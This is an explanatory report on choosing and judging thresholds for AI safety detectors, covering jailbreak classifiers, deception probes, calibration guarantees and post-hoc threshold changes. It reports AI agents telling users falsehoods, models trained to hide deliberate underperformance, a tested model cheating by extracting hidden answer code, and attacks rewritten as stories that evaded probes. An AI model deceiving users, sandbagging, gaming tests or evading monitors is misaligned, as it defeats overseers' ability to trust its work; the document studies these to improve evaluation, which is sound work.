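Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the table, the harmful request scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

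The area under the ROC curve averages over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a product can usually tolerate only a small part of that range. In *AgentDecept*, for example, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressure that made an honest report awkward. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise runs in which the agent had told the user something false. The probe for false claims had an area of 0.979, but with the cut-off set to a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 18.9% of those runs. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

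There were only 37 deceptive runs, so the 18.9% is seven runs and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%. An AI judge supplied the labels. Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn rather than per run. Their agents took 16 turns on average, so if alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs.

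The area under a curve can also pool easy cases with hard ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an area of 0.94 on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. Some of the deceptive replies came from models instructed to deceive, and the detector separated those from truthful replies almost perfectly. It barely distinguished uninstructed deception from truthful replies, and that is surely the kind of deception a safety team most wants to find.

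The area under the precision-recall curve is a popular alternative to the area under the ROC curve when real cases are rare. According to *Resolving power* (2023), each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other, and the two areas agree on which detector is better if one detector's curve lies above the other's throughout. When the detectors' curves cross, the areas can disagree, and the precision-recall area then favours the detector that does better at low false-positive rates. But estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and cases rare. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) adds that the ranking of detectors can change if the test set's base rate differs from the real one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that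 the precision-recall area is better for rare cases, and show that it can favour improvements for groups in which real cases are more common.

Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve makes a good pass-fail measure. A criterion can instead use the detector's recall at the false-positive rate at which it will run. If nobody has fixed that rate yet, *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* offers the compromise of measuring the area under the ROC curve only over the false-positive rates that might be usable.

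### Four ways to choose the cut-off

The most common method in recent AI work is to fix the false-positive rate. With a maximum of 10%, the filter in the table would use a cut-off of 0.90 and catch half the harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) sets several of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The method is practical because harmless examples are plentiful and it doesn't require knowing the base rate or deciding how much a miss matters, but it sets no limit on misses.

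Fixing a minimum recall instead puts catching harmful requests ahead of avoiding false alarms. To catch at least 90% of harmful requests, the filter in the table would need a cut-off of 0.40, which flags half the harmless ones. That would be intolerable if every flagged request were refused, but it can make sense if a flag only triggers a second check. In one of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set a first classifier that uses little compute to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and passed about 10% of traffic on to a second classifier that uses more.

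Youden's index is recall minus the false-positive rate, and this method chooses the cut-off where the index is highest. In the table, that cut-off is 0.70, where the index is 75% − 17% = 58 points. Many papers use balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the detector does not flag. It equals (1 + Youden's index)/2, so it is highest at the same cut-off.

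The last method is to minimise the expected loss from errors. It requires the most information, but it also reveals the assumptions behind the other three.

### The cost rule

Let π be the base rate. The expected cost per request is

π × (cost of a miss) × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × (false-positive rate)

Lowering the cut-off slightly raises recall by a small amount r and the false-positive rate by a small amount f. The change saves π × (cost of a miss) × r and adds (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × f. It is worth making as long as the saving is larger, which means as long as r/f, the slope of the ROC curve at that point, is greater than

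(1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

On a smooth curve that flattens towards the right, the operating point with the lowest expected loss is where the slope equals this value. When harm is rare or false alarms are serious, that slope is steep, so the cut-off should be strict and the operating point will be near the left-hand edge.

An ROC curve from real data is a staircase, so Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, work with its convex hull, the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of the points. Only points on the hull can be the best choice for some base rate and some weighting of the two types of error. In the small table, three of the ten cut-offs (0.90, 0.70 and 0.40) are corners of the hull. The 0.90 cut-off is best if the required slope is above 1.5, 0.70 if it is between 0.75 and 1.5, and 0.40 if it is below 0.75.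 This helps when people can't agree on how to weight the errors, because they only need to agree on which of the three ranges contains the slope.

Youden's index selects the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 1. Evaluators who use it are therefore assuming that a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the proportion of requests that are harmful. If half the requests are harmful, the two errors are treated as equally bad. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a miss is treated as 9,999 times as bad, which may be reasonable for some harms, but evaluators may not realize they are assuming it.

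### One harmful request in 10,000

Take a filter that handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and compare two operating points on its curve.

At the lenient cut-off, recall is 95% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The filter catches 95 harmful requests and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. At the strict cut-off, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The filter catches 80 harmful requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 7.4% of its alarms are correct.

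The strict setting looks far better to whoever reviews the alarms, but it misses 20 harmful requests instead of five. Which setting is better overall depends on how bad those 15 extra misses are compared with false alarms. The next table gives the total harm from each option's errors, in units of one false alarm.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
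| 10 | 10,049 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,499 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 600 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 201,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the lenient cut-off does less harm overall, even though more than 99% of its alarms are false. If a miss is as bad as fewer than 600 false alarms, the stricter cut-off does less harm, and below about 12, having no filter does the least.

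The choice between the two cut-offs depends as much on the base rate as on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the better cut-off would change at the point where a miss is 60 times as bad as a false alarm. At one in 100,000, it would change at 6,000 times. Developers rarely know the base rate within a factor of ten, because they learn of harmful requests mostly through the detectors whose misses they are trying to count.

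A developer who picks the strict cut-off over the lenient one has acted as if a miss is less bad than 600 false alarms. It seems better to say so, even though some people object to putting a number on a miss when the harm might be a biological attack. How bad a false alarm is also depends partly on the system's design. Refusing a chemistry student does more harm than sending the exchange to a second classifier, so a two-stage system can use a much more lenient cut-off in its first stage.

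Kramár and colleagues chose each cut-off by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. On their validation data, this sum came to 50 times the false-positive rate on ordinary requests plus 5 times the miss rate on attacks, so the required slope of the ROC curve is 10. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an assumed figure, not Google's), one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

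Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 on misses instead of 5, which raises the required slope to 50 and means one miss counts as much as about 200 false alarms, fewer than before. Their selected type of probe flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks with the weight at 5, compared with 0.21% and 16.7% at 1. The two versions may come from different training runs. The average slope between these two points is about 17, which falls between the required slopes of 10 and 50, as the rule predicts. They disclose that they began with a weight of 1 and raised it after seeing very high miss rates, so they chose the ratio of the weights after seeing results.

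### What 1,000 harmless examples can show

A test with 1,000 harmless examples can hardly measure the 0.1% false-positive rate that the strict cut-off depends on. One false alarm gives an observed rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from 25 to about 5,600 false alarms per million requests. With recall at 80%, precision could be anywhere from 76% down to 1.4%.

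To get one false alarm in 1,000 harmless examples, the cut-off has to fall between the two highest-scoring ones. The operating point therefore depends on two unusual prompts, and a different sample would have had different ones.

Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 harmless examples. A filter on a popular product can get these from ordinary traffic, although someone must check that the flagged ones really are harmless. For a deception detector that needs a full agent run per example, collecting that many is very expensive. If a paper reports recall "at 0.1% false positives" from a small test set, the actual false-positive rate is in effect unknown.

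### Guarantees from calibration data

Good practice is to choose the cut-off on one set of examples, the calibration data, and judge the detector on another, because results on the examples used to choose a cut-off overstate how well it works. Kramár and colleagues also used different kinds of requests in the two sets, with harmless requests unrelated to coding in the validation set and only coding requests in the test set.

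A small calibration error can change a headline result. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran a deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The described method averaged the scores of the tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) within each calibration sample before setting the cut-off, but the released code set it from individual token scores pooled across all the samples. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

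Two statistical methods turn calibration data into a guarantee. The first, Neyman-Pearson classification, caps one kind of error and minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) introduces a procedure for any detector that gives a score. The calculation is the same as for the pass mark in the first section. To be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most 1%, the developer sets the cut-off so that no more than four of 1,000 harmless calibration examples score above it.

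The second method, conformal risk control, caps the *average* error over many possible calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced it, and *CORA* (2026), which applies it to AI agents that operate mobile apps, gives the formula. The developer chooses the most lenient cut-off for which

(errors in the calibration data + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the cap. For a cap of 1% and 1,000 examples, this allows nine errors. The difference between the two guarantees is larger than it sounds:

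| Method, with a 1% cap | False alarms allowed in 1,000 | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson at 95% confidence | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |

A developer calibrates a given filter only once, so a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets may not be very reassuring. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and suggests the high-probability kind when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration samples. That kind requires a more conservative cut-off and usually a larger calibration set. For a false-alarm cap of 0.1%, 1,000 examples are too few for a high-probability guarantee. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000, even if there are no false alarms among them.

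Both methods can cap misses instead of false alarms, but this requires harmful examples for calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes controlling the false-negative rate as a standard use of the conformal method.

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeable data, meaning that calibration and future examples could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee assumes that future harmless requests come from the same population as the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) names exchangeability as one of the two main limitations of conformal risk control. The other is that the error must be monotone, meaning that it never reverses direction as the cut-off rises. False-positive rates and miss rates are monotone, but precision is not. In the small table, it falls from 100% to 67%, then rises to 75%. A developer therefore cannot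 use the standard method to guarantee that, say, half of all alarms will be correct.

The cap is also easy to misread. *CORA* blocks any action whose risk score is too high, and describes a 1% cap as ensuring that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula divides the number of harmful executed actions by the number of all proposed actions. If the system blocked half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful without exceeding the cap.

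### Published operating points

Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons requests have the best-documented operating points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test on jailbreak attempts held out from training, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

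The paper's other main finding is that over 3,000 hours of human attacks produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. Those attacks were made on an earlier prototype with a much higher refusal rate, not on the filter that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor, in which a probe on the protected model's activations scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores. They ran it in the background on production traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most one flag in five could be correct.

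The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the last-generation system in the same comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of that fall cannot come from the new design. Two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Compute use improved most, falling to 3.5% of the last generation's.

There is less evidence on missed attacks. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous-generation system. Because they found only one, the 95% interval for the new rate runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the old rate of 0.019.

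| Detector | Alarms on ordinary or harmless material | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, improved classifiers | 0.38 points more refusals on production traffic | Over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts (whole system) |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | 0.05% of production traffic flagged | All but one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | 0.7% of harmless coding requests | 91% of short attacks |
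| Cooney and colleagues, corrected version of an earlier probe | 1% false-positive rate | 73% of deceptive replies |
| Zhang and colleagues, probe for false claims | 1% of neutral turns | 19% of runs with false claims |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because a false-positive rate depends on both the detector and the population it is tested on. The probe from Kramár and colleagues flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous breach happened. A company could truthfully advertise either figure as the probe's false-positive rate.

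### When users, topics or attackers change

Some changes do not affect the ROC curve. If harmful requests become ten times as common but look the same as before, recall and the false-positive rate at each cut-off stay the same. Precision rises, and the cut-off that minimizes expected loss shifts so that more requests are flagged. The developer only has to recalculate that cut-off.

A change in the harmless requests is worse, because it moves the false-positive rate itself. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on harmless prompts that were padded with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that flagged 1.1% of short harmless requests flagged 82% of these long ones. Length also raised the miss rate of a different probe, which missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, although its false-positive rate on long prompts was 0%. The design they selected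 missed only 3% of long attacks, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that an AI red-teamer had rewritten as stories.

With deception detectors, there is a similar gap between the lies researchers can produce and the ones they worry about. Cooney and colleagues set the cut-offs of three detectors to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, then tested the detectors on models prompted to lie and on models they had trained to hide something, such as deliberate underperformance in maths. For the corrected probe's design, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, which is barely better than guessing.

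The area under its ROC curve fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Any curve with an area of 0.75 contains a cut-off with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.64, so part of the collapse seems to come from a badly placed cut-off. The rest is a loss of signal, which recalibration could not restore. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 at a cut-off of 8 out of 10, which the researchers had picked by rule of thumb. But the researchers had also used the written reasoning to confirm that the models knew they were lying, which favoured this detector.

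Attackers break the assumptions most thoroughly because they can rewrite a request until it gets past the filter, and no calibration set is exchangeable with requests chosen that way. For misuse, a statistical cap on misses therefore holds only for attacks like those in the calibration data, and developers need red-teaming to learn about other attacks.

A developer would also notice a rise in false alarms sooner than a rise in misses. When harm is rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the share of traffic flagged is a good running estimate of the false-positive rate, and a jump would appear within days. A rise in misses is harder to see because a missed request looks like an ordinary one. A developer who adjusts the cut-off whenever complaints come in will therefore tend to reduce false alarms over time at the expense of missing more harmful requests.

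A developer can prevent this without locking in a cut-off that becomes outdated by pre-specifying the procedure for choosing it. The procedure would state the maximum false positive rate and the minimum recall, the populations on which to measure each, the confidence required, and when to recalibrate. The cut-off could then change with the data, but the developer would have to withdraw or rebuild the detector if no cut-off met both limits.

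## Why a threshold chosen after the results misleads

A developer who has recorded a criterion can still replace it after seeing the scores, which gives an unsafe system more than one chance to pass. Suppose ten criteria would all look reasonable, and an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each by luck. If the ten are independent, the system has a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of passing at least one. With fourteen, the chance rises to about 51%.

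Picking the criterion after seeing the results is as lax as the second section's rule of passing any one of ten tests. Anyone who reads that rule can work out how lax it is, but when the developer picks the criterion afterwards, readers see only a single test with an advertised error rate of 5%.

Real criteria usually overlap, often because they score the same replies, and this lowers the chance of passing at least one. If the ten scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, that chance is about 25%. It is about 12% with a correlation of 0.9 and 5% if the ten criteria always agree, so even heavily overlapping criteria can more than double the error rate.

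### How much each change matters

In the chatbot test from the second section (400 prompts, a 5% limit and at most 12 harmful replies), the size of the problem depends on what the developer changes. The table gives the chance that a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% will pass if the developer makes one further change whenever the model would otherwise fail.

| What the developer does after a fail | Chance of passing |
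|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Switches to a second measure, or a second grader, that is equally strict | 4% to 7% |
| Discards up to three harmful replies as "ambiguous" | 15% |
| Repeats the test on fresh prompts, up to five tests in all | 17% |
| Tests ten equally bad versions on fresh prompts and reports the best | 31% |
| Raises the limit from 5% to 7% | 47% |

Moving the threshold after seeing the results does the most damage. Every model that passes at 5% also passes at 7%, so a developer who would accept 7% if necessary has had a 7% limit all along, which allows 19 failures. If the developer would set the limit just above whatever the model scores, every model passes and the verdict is worthless.

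Swapping the measure (called outcome switching in drug trials) does less harm in this example because the two measures are equally strict. Using a second grader has a similar effect, although a human grader's standards can also drift unintentionally. Dropping just three of 400 replies is enough to roughly quadruple the error rate, even though it looks like routine cleanup.

A developer can also combine these changes. Running up to five tests and discarding up to three replies from each gives a 56% chance of a pass. If the developer keeps testing with new prompts, even a much worse model will eventually pass.

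Reporting the best of several versions distorts the score as well as the verdict. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of 5% and each is tested in 400 trials, the best one will show 13 or 14 failures on average, or about 3.4%. Its low score is due to chance, so it will fail more often in deployment than the score suggests.

### One honest analysis can still be biased

A threshold chosen after the results can mislead even if the researcher runs only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish running many tests and reporting the best from running a single test chosen in light of the data. They write the second procedure as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, T is the test and φ is all the choices that go into it, such as which cases to exclude. If the researcher had fixed those choices beforehand, the procedure would be T(y; φ).

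"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, as would an effect only among women. A researcher who notices the pattern in men and tests only that has run one test. But if the pattern had appeared in women instead, the same researcher would have tested women and found the result just as convincing.

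Gelman and Loken also discuss a published study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The result for American participants became significant only after the researchers removed two questionnaire items that were unreliable in that sample. Gelman and Loken accept that the decision may have made sense, but it depended on the data. This matters because, as Rubin (2017) explains in *the garden of forking paths*, the items would have looked reliable in other samples from the same population, and the researchers would have kept them.

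A safety evaluation can have a higher error rate than the team believes, even if the team ran only one analysis. Suppose a team uses one automated grader, but if the model failed, it would read the flagged replies, conclude that the grader was too strict and switch to another. An unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing with each grader. If those chances are independent, its overall chance of passing is 5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%. In just over half of these false passes, the first grader passed the model, so the team has no second analysis to disclose. The procedure's error rate is still almost double the 5% the team believes it to be.

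A 5% error rate describes how often a procedure goes wrong across all the data it might be applied to, so it depends on what the team would have done if the data had been different. This can seem unfair, because it counts something the team never did against it, and Gelman and Loken call this aspect of the reasoning "somewhat paradoxical". They add that the problem is small when real differences are large and measurements are precise. For example, a model that fails 48% of the time will exceed a 5% failure limit with any sensible grader.

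### Cut-offs chosen and judged on the same data

Medical researchers have measured this bias for diagnostic tests, where a cut-off on a scale separates "probably ill" from "probably well". In many studies, researchers choose the cut-off that works best in their own patients, then report its accuracy in those same patients. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) examined how much this exaggerates accuracy and whether other methods of choosing the cut-off would help. Most early work on the question used simulated patients with hypothetical score distributions and found that the exaggeration was worst in small samples.

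Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, used data from real patients instead. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression. They treated this pool as the whole population and found that the best cut-off by Youden's index was a score of 8. At that cut-off, the questionnaire identified 80.4% of people with major depression (its recall, called sensitivity in medicine).

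They then drew 1,000 imaginary studies of each of four sizes from the pool. They found the best cut-off in each study and compared its apparent recall with the true 80.4%. They also recorded what each study would have reported with the cut-off fixed at 8.

| Participants per study | Average error in recall, cut-off chosen on the same data | Average error in recall, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
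| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

With 100 participants, the "best" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 and was the right one in only 17% of the studies. With 1,000, it still ranged from 5 to 11. A sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression, so the cut-off that scores best is often one that happens to suit those ten. The share of healthy people correctly cleared was within one percentage point of the true value at every sample size, probably because each sample had about nine times as many healthy people as people with depression.

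Small samples are the norm in this field, and the median sample size of the 100 original studies was 194. Levis and colleagues cite a review of depression questionnaires in which 76% of studies found that the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using their own cut-off. Much of that disagreement could be due to chance.

The comparison makes the fixed cut-off look slightly better than it should, because the researchers fixed it at the value they already knew was best. If they had fixed it at 12, the estimate of its accuracy would have been just as unbiased, but the cut-off would have been worse. Fixing a criterion in advance makes the measurement trustworthy but doesn't make the criterion a good one.

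A reader usually can't tell from a published result that the threshold was chosen afterwards. *Dichotomization*, a paper on splitting continuous measurements into categories, argues that reporting one preferred cut-off out of several replaces random error with non-random error, which ordinary statistical tests do not account for. Levis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at every cut-off, so that readers can compare the chosen one with the rest.

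### What reusing a test set can do in theory

AI developers face a further problem because they use the same test many times. They usually guard against overfitting (learning quirks of particular data that don't generalise) by holding back a test set that plays no part in training. This works only once, because if the developer looks at the score, changes the model and tests it again, the held-out data have started to shape the model.

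Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how far this can go with data that contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. No method can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. Their imaginary analyst then followed a common recipe:

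1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label in the training data.
2. Check the correlation on the held-out data, and keep the attribute only if both correlations point the same way and exceed a minimum size.
3. Take the 500 surviving attributes with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on each label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, but only about 50% on fresh data. Each attribute was kept partly because it did well on the held-out data by chance, and these small chance effects added up across 500 attributes to a convincing result.

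One remedy is Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If the held-out result is close to the training result, the program reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it reports the held-out result with random noise added and deducts from a limited budget. In theory, an analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Thresholdout worked in the experiment, though with less strict settings than the proof requires.

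Reusing a test can do less harm when the developer learns less from each result. Suppose a tester returns only "pass" or "fail", and the developer submits a changed model after each fail. If the developer learns nothing else about the test, the sequence of models is in effect fixed in advance, because each new submission follows the same result. If each unacceptable model has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one of four passes is then at most 20%. This simple limit doesn't apply if the developer also sees the scores, or which prompts the model got wrong.

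### How much reuse has inflated scores in practice

The problem has been milder in practice than the theory suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but the models still ranked in nearly the same order.

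The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats that fall as evidence that researchers had gradually fitted their designs to the old test set. The original study attributes it to slightly harder images in the new set. The study's explanation seems better supported, because every point of improvement on the old ImageNet set came with more than a point on the new one. If overfitting had caused the fall, one would expect later models to lose the most, since researchers had more opportunity to adapt them to the old test, but those models lost the least.

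*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a study of Kaggle, a site where thousands of teams compete on the same data and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The public rankings predicted the rankings on private data very well, which the position paper describes as deeply surprising.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made the most direct measurement in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared two ways of choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. In each run they tried 30 combinations and picked the one that scored best either on a separate validation set or on the test set, which textbooks forbid.

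Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, and on some the effect was detectable after about three combinations. But the inflation was usually small. In 20 of the 24 pairings of model design and benchmark in the main results, it averaged less than the ordinary variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, the two methods led to the same test score 41% and 48% of the time, nearly always because they had selected the same settings. Rankings hardly changed when every model had the same advantage.

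Most of this reassurance concerns rankings, but a pass-fail criterion depends on the absolute score. If every model's accuracy drops by a tenth on new data, the ranking stays the same, but any model that had narrowly cleared a fixed threshold now fails. Even small inflation matters near a threshold. Fregonara and colleagues found that scores on the image benchmarks were inflated by about half a standard deviation. If a safety test had the same inflation relative to its noise, a model exactly at the limit would pass 13% of the time instead of 5%.

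Choosing which score to report after seeing the results misleads more when only some developers can do it and nobody else knows. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

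To see how much scores vary by luck alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. This 17-point gap is within the margins of error, about 20 points either way, so choosing the higher score is misleading. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

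The total advantage is harder to estimate. The paper reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Some of the gain from testing different versions is also real, since one version may be better than the others. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic that produces the basic bias.

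### One scoring choice, three results

A scoring choice can matter far more than sampling error. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

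METR calculated the time horizon three ways:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the lowest is roughly level with the figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model above 30 hours (an invented limit). Going by the estimates alone, Sol would be under the limit by the first method and far over it by the other two. Someone who chose a method after seeing all three numbers would also be choosing whether Sol needed the stronger safeguards.

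Counting a cheating run as a failure, which is METR's standard rule, seems fair because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have succeeded without cheating, so in a test meant to rule out danger, this rule gives the most reassuring result of the three methods. Discarding the runs removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

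METR had a standard rule before it tested Sol, and could have published only the 11.3-hour result. It deserves credit for publishing all three results and stating that it considered none of them robust. Readers can see that its conclusion that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement was a judgement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities.

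### Telling a correction from tuning

Sticking to a criterion can mislead as badly as changing it after the results. The Naptime team showed that GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher at exploiting software flaws when it had better tools. A developer who kept using the original test to clear models after that would be following the rule but getting a false pass. Despite their warnings, Gelman and Loken think it "completely reasonable" for scientists to refine their hypotheses after seeing the data.

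A change made after the results is a correction rather than tuning if the reason for it would have held had the result gone the other way. Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration error in a deception probe. Fixing it lowered the score, but it would have been an error even if fixing it had raised the score. Loosening a limit because it was "too strict for a model this useful" is tuning, because nobody would have proposed a stricter limit if the model had passed easily.

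The reason for each change can meet this standard even when the process as a whole does not. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 harmful replies to 400 prompts. The grader catches 12 of them, misses eight, and wrongly flags eight harmless replies, so its count is also 20 and the model fails. The developer rereads the 20 flagged replies and correctly removes the eight false alarms. The new count of 12 is a pass, but it is less accurate than the old one because the eight missed replies are still uncounted. The developer would have had no reason to reread anything after a pass. The fair procedure is to check a sample of the unflagged replies as well, whether the model passes or fails.

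Nobody can observe what a team would have done with a different result, and people who want a model released may sincerely believe they would have made the same change anyway. The team's other decisions are better evidence. If a grader is too strict now, it was probably too strict for last year's model, so a team making a real correction should be willing to regrade that model too, even if it has already been released and the new verdict might be embarrassing.

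Even a threshold reset for a sound reason needs fresh prompts. If a developer resets it because of a flaw that the results revealed, and then judges the model on those same results, the new threshold has the same problem as a diagnostic cut-off chosen and tested on the same patients. Where fresh prompts are unavailable or too expensive, the developer can at least publish the verdict under both the old threshold and the new one, much as METR did with its three scoring methods.

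## AI evaluation studies that fixed their criteria first

Some AI researchers set their criteria before they collect data, then publish the verdicts even when they dislike them. The usual method is preregistration, in which the researcher deposits the criteria and analysis plan with a date that others can check. Four studies from 2026 that worked this way all reported results that went against what their authors had hoped for or predicted, and all four plans turned out to have gaps.

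### A two-point margin for agent software

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard tested whether a model's safety scores still hold when it runs inside a scaffold. Six models answered four sets of questions, both directly and through three scaffolds. The questions covered social bias (the BBQ benchmark), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model separately, and combines the answers.

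Gringras registered a margin of ±2 percentage points for the equivalence test. He collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the exclusions were sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini.

| Set-up | Safe answers overall | Change in points (95% interval) | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 84.4% | 34.1% |
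| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 64.2% | 34.2% |

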